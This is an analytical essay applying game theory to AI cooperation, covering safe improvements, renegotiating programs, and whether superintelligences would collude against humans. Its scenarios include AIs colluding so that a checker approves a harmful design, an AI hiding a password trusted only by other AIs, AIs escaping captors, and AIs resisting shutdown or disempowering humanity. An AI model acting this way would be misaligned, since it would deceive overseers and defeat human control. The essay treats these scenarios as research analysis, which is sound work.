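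The agreement keeps some crashes because the threat of a crash has to shrink in proportion to everything else. If the designers replaced every crash with both agents swerving, an agent could never lose by writing "dare", and it would gain whenever the other wrote "swerve". Both agents would then have reason to dare. If they did, each player would get 3, so a designer who would otherwise have won would get 2 less.

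Some games have no improvement of this kind. In the Chicken game used in earlier sections, each driver gets 6 if both swerve. Their total of 12 is the highest possible, so any safe improvement would have to leave these payoffs unchanged. Narrowing the gaps between 6 and the other payoffs would lower the 7 that a driver gets by going straight while the other swerves, and widening them would lower the 2 that the other driver gets. Payments between the drivers can't solve this, but Sauerberg and Oesterheld show that improvements exist in nearly every game that is not constant-sum if the players can also sell an outsider a security whose value depends on the token game's result, much like an insurance contract.

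The approach depends on agents playing the new game as they would have played the old one. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025), which studies commitments that others can verify after the fact, formally assumes this for games with the same structure and no strictly dominated options. The assumption is natural for idealised agents, but it may not hold for people or current AI systems. Drivers play Crawford's two traffic games differently even though the games have the same structure, and language models' aggressive strategies took over more often when Zúñiga Bolívar disguised the Prisoner's Dilemma. If one designer's agent were tougher in the token game than in the original, that designer would gain and the other would lose, so the improvement would no longer be safe.

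### Choosing among safe improvements

A game with one safe improvement often has several. In the example with the option to concede, the designers could instead add 2 to only the first player's payoff in every outcome, or to only the second player's. Both changes are safe, but each designer prefers the one that benefits her. If they insist on different improvements, they are left with the original game. Oesterheld and Conitzer called this the "SPI selection problem".

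DiGiovanni and colleagues offer a partial solution for agents that can read each other's code. In their main example, two AI assistants schedule a meeting. Their principals get 3 and 1 if both assistants choose the first slot, 1 and 3 if both choose the second, 1 each if both choose the third, and nothing if the assistants choose different slots. Each principal might expect the other's assistant to yield to a firm demand, and so submit a program that always chooses her own favourite slot. Each program is then a best response to its principal's beliefs, but the two programs choose different slots and the meeting never takes place.

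A renegotiating program contains a default program. It first works out what would happen if the two programs' defaults played each other. If the result is inefficient, it looks for an improvement that the other program also accepts. If they find none, both play their defaults. Here, both programs might accept the third slot as a replacement for a missed meeting.

Each program offers a set of acceptable outcomes, which can depend on the other program, so that the two don't have to specify the same improvement. A rule known to both designers, called a selection function, then chooses an efficient outcome from those in both sets. The designers have to use the same rule, but they have no reason to disagree about it, because each can obtain the same results under any rule by changing the set her program offers.

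DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, each player is willing to use a program that guarantees her at least her lowest payoff among the efficient outcomes. In the scheduling game, the efficient outcomes lie between the first and second slots, so each player gets at least 1. If a player's program would get her less than this minimum, she can also offer outcomes that raise the other player's payoff only to his own minimum, which gives him no reason to hold out for more. If she also offered outcomes that were better for him, he might withdraw his acceptance of the outcome she likes best.

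The proof assumes that players know each other's payoffs and that their programs can recognise whether another program renegotiates. It also requires players to be certain of two things about the others:

- Nobody will treat a program worse merely because it is able to renegotiate.
- Nobody will respond to the added outcomes by withdrawing acceptance of others.

The selection function must not make anyone worse off when the programs add outcomes that everyone likes at least as much as the previous result. Finally, a player who expects the same payoff from two programs must choose the one that accepts more outcomes.

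The requirement of certainty is hard to meet, because a designer with a reputation for toughness might punish any sign of flexibility to discourage compromise. Even a small chance of this could keep others from renegotiating.

The guaranteed payoffs can also be low. In the Chicken game from earlier sections, each driver gets between 2 and 7 in the efficient outcomes, so the guarantee is 2. This is better than crashing every time, but if the programs agree on nothing except 2 each, they can get those payoffs only by randomising, and they crash more than half the time. DiGiovanni and colleagues show that, without further assumptions, players may get no more than these minimum payoffs even if they renegotiate repeatedly.

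### How much the designers have to agree on

Designers who agree on less generally get a weaker guarantee:

| Approach | What the designers must agree on | What they secure |
|---|---|---|
| One joint agent | Its goals and who controls it | No conflict between separate agents |
| Matching learning algorithms | A welfare measure, one equilibrium that maximises it, and how agents form beliefs | The best outcome by that measure |
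| A procedure for high-stakes encounters | How to judge proposals, respond to refusals and settle on common estimates | Protection in those encounters only |
| Norm-adaptive agents | At least one standard of fairness that all accept, and a way to find it | Cooperation by that standard |
| Token game | One particular improvement and how to enforce it | At least the default outcome for everyone |
| Renegotiating programs | A recognisable program format and a selection function | Each player's lowest efficient payoff, if the assumptions hold |

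The approaches also differ in the enforcement they need. Token games need binding contracts that cover the agents' later actions, and renegotiating programs need code that others can read and trust. A learning equilibrium needs neither, as long as each designer believes that the others will deploy what they promised. Rival designers who cannot enforce contracts and will not reveal their code can therefore still use one, but they first have to resolve their disagreement about which equilibrium to use.

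## Whether cooperation among superintelligences would include humans

Agreements between designers protect humans only if the agents want what their designers want. Agents with other goals might cooperate well, but only with each other. In *AGI Ruin*, a list of reasons to expect advanced AI to kill everyone, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2022) imagines a world containing humanity and twenty superintelligences that have different goals. He claims this world has a "natural and obvious" equilibrium in which "the 20 superintelligences cooperate with each other but not with humanity".

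Yudkowsky gives no model. His one stated reason is that humans can't reason reliably about the code of superintelligences, and so can't take part in their agreements. To reach his conclusion, the argument seems to need four premises:

1. The AIs gain more by working together than by fighting.
2. They can predict or verify each other's behaviour well enough to rely on an agreement, and humans cannot.
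3. Humans have little to offer the AIs, and little that would hurt them if humans withheld it.
4. None of the AIs cares what happens to humans.

Yudkowsky's next item illustrates how such an agreement could work. Humans ask one AI to design a molecular machine and another to check the design. They don't know that the designing AI wants to fill the universe with staples and the checking AI wants to fill it with paperclips. The designing AI could commit to sharing half the universe with any checker that approves its design. If the checker can verify this commitment, it gains far more by approving the design than by reporting it. Yudkowsky concludes that any group of sufficiently intelligent agents can probably behave as a single agent, so humans can't stay safe by setting AIs against each other. Eric Drexler, who has written about advanced AI since the 1980s, disagrees and thinks that designers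 can avoid collusion among AI systems.

### Why sophisticated agents need not be generous

One might hope that superintelligent agents would cooperate with humans for the same reason they cooperate with each other. Under some decision theories, an agent chooses as if its choice also determined every accurate prediction of it. Two such agents who understand each other cooperate in a one-round Prisoner's Dilemma, because each knows that if it were going to defect, the other would have predicted this and defected too.

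Nate Soares, who works with Yudkowsky at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that these agents cooperate only when doing so gets them more of what they want, not out of friendliness. They would defect against a rock with the word "cooperate" written on it, because the rock's move doesn't depend on theirs.

Soares thinks humans would be in much the same position as the rock. Suppose humans have locked up an AI and offer to release it in return for half the universe. Once free, it gets half if it keeps its promise and everything if it doesn't. Let r be the probability that humans release the AI if it is going to keep its promise, and s the probability that they release it if it isn't. Keeping the promise is worthwhile for the AI only if

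r/2 ≥ s.

Humans must therefore be at least twice as likely to release an honest AI as a treacherous one. If they only estimate that such AIs are honest half the time and decide to take the risk, they are equally likely to release either kind, and the AI gets twice as much by betraying them as by being honest.

If humans ask for only 1% of the universe, r needs to be only about 1% larger than s. Soares replies that a superintelligence could study humans closely enough to become almost certain that they could not have told whether this particular AI would keep its word. Giving them even a very small share would then gain it nothing.

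An AI could also make itself trustworthy to other AIs but not to humans. Soares imagines one that hides a password in a part of its code that humans don't understand. It cooperates with any agent that can find the password and betrays everyone else. He thinks humans who understood an AI well enough to rule this out could probably build one that shared their goals, so they would not need the bargain. He also expects a real superintelligence to manipulate its captors or break out long before reaching an agreement with them.

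Soares makes a good case that decision theory alone gives an AI no reason to be generous. But in the bargain he considers, humans hand over power in a single irreversible step. If they could hand it over gradually, they could stop as soon as the AI broke a promise, much as players in a repeated game stop cooperating with a defector. They would not need to understand the AI's code. This works only while humans can still stop the AI. If both sides know when humans will lose that ability, the AI has no reason to keep its promises afterwards, so humans should not give up that ability. They would also need to prevent anyone else from releasing a rival AI in the meantime.

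### The least that humans could get

An equilibrium guarantees each player only her minimax value, so the folk theorem allows equilibria that exclude humans as well as ones that include them.

Suppose two AIs and humanity divide 100 units in every round. Each AI can secure 30 units whatever the others do, and humanity can secure 1. If the players are patient enough, humanity's share in equilibrium can be anything from just above 1 to just below 40. For example, the AIs might get 49 each and humanity 2, or 33 each and humanity 34. Both divisions are Pareto efficient, so requiring efficiency doesn't rule out the one that is worse for humans.

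In the more equal division, each AI protects humanity from the other. If one AI seizes 33 of humanity's 34 units, the other players can limit it to 30 units in every later round. It gains 33 units once and then loses 3 per round, so it has no reason to seize them if its discount factor is at least 0.92.

The AIs could also agree to stop protecting humanity. Suppose together they can take everything except the 1 unit humanity can secure, and humans are too weak to help one AI much against the other. The AIs can then share 99 units between them, and both can gain by abandoning any arrangement that gives them less in total. If groups can change strategies together, as the definition of a strong equilibrium allows, humanity gets exactly 1 unit.

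If humanity can secure 20 units, it gets at least 20 in every equilibrium, even if the AIs act together. So humans would benefit from a higher minimax value however the players select an equilibrium. They might raise it, for example, by controlling resources that the AIs cannot seize.

Humans may also be able to withhold something the AIs value. Suppose humans can still secure only 1 unit, but the AIs lose 30 if humans stop working for them. The AIs can then share only 69 without human cooperation, so they would do better to accept some divisions that give humanity more than 1.

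| What humanity can do | Its share if players can only deviate alone | Its share if the AIs can also deviate together |
|---|---|---|
| Secure 1 | 1 to 40 | 1 |
| Secure 20 | 20 to 40 | 20 |
| Secure 1, and cost the AIs 30 by refusing to work | 1 to 40 | 1 to 31 |

Humans would be in a very different position if they could tip the balance between the AIs. Suppose humanity can secure 20 alone, and either AI can secure 70 together with humanity. If the AIs get 40 each and humanity gets 20, the first AI can offer humanity 25 and keep 45. The second AI, left with 30, can respond by offering humanity 26 and keeping 44. No division is safe from every alliance, so an alliance of the two AIs is no more natural than one between humans and a single AI.

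*What would power seeking misaligned AGI actually do* uses evolutionary biology and game theory to look for outcomes other than the subjugation or eradication of humanity. It considers how "mutually-powerful" agents tend to reach an equilibrium. The example suggests that the requirement of mutual power matters a great deal, because humans who can't tip the balance have nothing to offer either AI as an ally.

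### Giving AI systems something to lose

Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, consider AIs that might win a conflict with humans but could not be sure of it. Salib is a legal scholar, and Goldstein is the philosopher who wrote about focal points in a war with AI. They argue that current law makes such a conflict likely because it treats an AI as its owner's property, and the owner has good reason to shut down or retrain an AI whose goals differ from the owner's. The AI therefore has reason to resist, and because governments would side with the owner, it may have reason to disempower humans in general.

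They model this as a game in which each side can either attack, meaning that it tries to disempower the other permanently, or ignore the other and pursue its own goals:

| | AIs attack | AIs ignore |
|---|---|---|
| **Humans attack** | 1000, 1000 | 5000, 0 |
| **Humans ignore** | 0, 5000 | 3000, 3000 |

This is a Prisoner's Dilemma, so mutual attack is the only equilibrium. Salib and Goldstein say that only the order of the payoffs matters, not the exact numbers. They acknowledge that one could model the situation as a Stag Hunt or Chicken, but chose the Prisoner's Dilemma partly because it is the hardest of the three to solve.

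They argue that threatening to punish AIs for bad behaviour would not help, because an AI that already expects humans to shut it down has nothing more to lose. They also doubt that a right not to be shut down would be enough, because humans could not credibly promise to respect it as AIs became more capable, and it would benefit AIs mainly at the expense of humans. With these payoffs, merely dividing the benefits of peace differently can't work either, because each side needs at least 5000 from peace to have no reason to attack a peaceful opponent, and peace produces only 6000 in total.

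Trade could increase that total. Salib and Goldstein propose giving AIs the right to make contracts, own property and sue those who harm them, as corporations can. Humans might, for instance, give an AI computing power in return for a cancer cure. A contract in which each side promised not to destroy the other would be worthless, because nobody would be left to sue if one side broke it. But courts could enforce billions of small contracts, and the expected gains from future trade would give both sides a reason to keep the peace.

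Suppose trade adds an amount g to each side's payoff from mutual peace and leaves the other payoffs unchanged. Mutual peace becomes an equilibrium if g is at least 2000. Mutual attack remains an equilibrium too, because trade doesn't help a side that is under attack. The game is then a Stag Hunt, in which a side does best to keep the peace if it thinks the other will do so with probability at least

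1000/(g − 1000).

A side must be certain that the other will choose peace if g is 2000, but needs to be only 50% sure if g is 3000 and 10% sure if g is 11,000. Large gains from trade therefore make peace much less risky, but they don't guarantee it. Salib and Goldstein argue that the law could serve as a focal point even when it cannot force either side to comply, which would help both sides expect peace.

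These rights would also make it possible to deter AIs with ordinary penalties such as fines, since an AI that owns property can lose it. The designer's promises to the stag hunters required something that the agents wanted and could not take. Fines have the advantage that the AIs' own property would serve as the deposit.

### Would AIs come to own nearly everything?

A common objection is that AIs with property rights would soon own almost all property. They could copy themselves, work without rest and reinvest what they earned. If their wealth grew by 30% a year and human wealth by 3%, AIs that started with 1% of all wealth would have 99% after about 40 years.

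Humans would be more than three times as rich as before in this example, so they might find a tiny share of a huge economy acceptable. The important questions are whether they could keep earning a living and whether anyone would protect their property.

Salib and Goldstein expect comparative advantage to keep human work valuable for longer than many people think. Suppose an AI can use a computer for an hour either to do research that it values at 1000 or to maintain ten servers. Maintaining one server then means giving up research worth 100. If a human can maintain one server in an hour, the AI gains by paying her anything less than 100 to do it, even though the AI is ten times faster.

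This example depends on computers being scarce. If the AI can rent another computer for 20 an hour, it can maintain each server for 2, so it has no reason to pay a human more than 2 per server. Humans could not live on that wage if the land and energy they needed cost more. They would then have to rely on what they already owned, and they could no longer put pressure on the AIs by refusing to work.

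The AIs might still protect human property because they rely on the same laws. If one of them could safely rob a human, the others might worry that their own property was less secure. But AIs that could verify each other's commitments could instead adopt rules that protect only agents able to make and verify such commitments. These rules would exclude humans without making any AI less secure. Property law can be an equilibrium whether it covers everyone or only AIs. Starting with law that covers everyone would help, because agents tend to stay in an equilibrium once they reach it, but two or more AIs that can renegotiate together may not stay there.

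### When the balance of power shifts

Two sides may be unable to keep a deal even if both prefer it to fighting. Goldstein explains this with political scientist James Fearon's bargaining model of war. Two sides compete for resources worth 1 in total. The first side would win a war with probability p, and war destroys a fraction d of the resources. The first side therefore expects p(1 − d) from war, and the second expects (1 − p)(1 − d).

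If war destroys a fraction d of the resources, the two sides' expected shares from fighting add up to 1 − d, so they can always find a division that both prefer to war. For example, if each has a 50% chance of winning and war destroys 20% of the resources, each expects 0.4 of the original total from fighting. Any division that gives each side between 0.4 and 0.6 is better for both.

War is still possible if AIs and humans disagree about who would win. Suppose the AIs think they have a 70% chance of winning, but humans put it at 40%. The AIs then demand at least 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56, and humans demand at least 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48. The demands add up to 1.04, so no division satisfies both. Goldstein thinks such disagreements are especially likely between humans and AIs, because AI capabilities are hard to measure and the two sides have never fought a war. Many humans might also refuse to believe that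 AIs could fight one.

A shift in power can cause war even if both sides agree about everything. Suppose they bargain twice, each time over resources worth 1, and a war in the first round decides who controls the resources in both. Humans have a 70% chance of winning now but will have only a 10% chance later. War again destroys 20% of the resources. If humans fight now, they expect

0.7 × 0.8 × 2 = 1.12.

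If humans wait, the AIs need to offer them only 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08 in the second round to prevent a war. Even if the AIs gave them everything in the first round, humans would get only 1.08 in total, so they would attack immediately.

Both sides would prefer a deal that gave humans 0.65 in each round. Humans would get 1.3 instead of 1.12, and the AIs would get 0.7 instead of the 0.48 they expect from an early war. But in the second round the AIs could get 0.72 by fighting and only 0.35 by keeping the deal. Humans know this, so they don't trust the AIs to keep the deal.

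The size and speed of the shift in power matter. In this example, the AIs could concede enough in the first round to avoid war if humans' later chance of winning were at least 15%. Goldstein cites Fearon's argument that rational sides may be able to avoid war when power shifts continuously, but he worries that AI capabilities could jump, so he proposes capping improvements in them. Some concessions would themselves shift power and so change the next round of bargaining. An AI that accepts an off-switch becomes weaker at once, and one that humans allow to improve itself becomes stronger.

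Trade has a similar drawback. It makes peace more valuable, but it could also make AIs richer and more powerful, and humans might want to attack before that happened. Salib and Goldstein discuss the worry that AIs would use contract rights to empower themselves, but argue that the expected effect is still beneficial in the cases where the rights make any difference. Their conclusion seems more plausible if trade grows faster than the AIs' chance of winning a war.

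Goldstein doesn't apply his model to the most unequal case, which he compares to humans stepping on ant-hills, because the stronger side then loses almost nothing by fighting. One can still apply the bargaining formulas to such a case, but they give humans little. If the AIs have a 99% chance of winning and war destroys 1% of the resources, humans can expect a deal that gives them between 1% and 2% of the resources.

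Salib and Goldstein likewise set aside AIs that could reliably overpower humanity, which might need nothing from humans and risk nothing by attacking them. They add that a superintelligent AI would not necessarily be that powerful, since it might still benefit from trade with humans. Their proposal and Yudkowsky's claim therefore mostly apply to different situations, and the main disagreement is over how long trade could prevent conflict.

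### What the theorems leave open

The folk theorem and the results on code-reading agents show that Yudkowsky's equilibrium is possible, but not that it is natural or obvious, because they also allow equilibria in which humans do well. The argument that AIs acting together would hold humans to their minimax value is stronger, but it depends on what the AIs can do without humans and whether humans can divide them.

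Those are empirical questions, and researchers could investigate some of them before superintelligent agents exist. They could test whether AIs from different developers can make agreements that human monitors fail to notice. They could also measure how much of the work of making chips, generating power and running data centres still needs people. Favourable answers would be reassuring only for a while, because the AIs' abilities and their dependence on humans could change quickly.

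Yudkowsky's claim that sufficiently intelligent agents would probably act as one is a conjecture. Agents that can verify a deal still have to choose one, and twenty AIs with different goals could disagree about how to divide the universe, just as rival designers could disagree about what is fair. The AIs might fight each other, which could be as bad for humans as an agreement that excluded them. Salib and Goldstein's expectation that trade with humans will stay valuable is also a conjecture.

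The AIs might not all be indifferent to humans, and a single exception could change the outcome. Suppose one of the twenty can secure 5 units out of 100 and wants to spend them on humans. Humans could then get 5 units even if they could secure nothing themselves and could not understand the AIs' code. The other nineteen would not have to care about humans, only keep their agreement with that AI. Soares mentions a more remote version, in which an AI that has killed everyone sells its records of human minds to aliens who pity humans. He points out that humans would then owe their survival to the aliens' compassion, not to the AI's decision theory.
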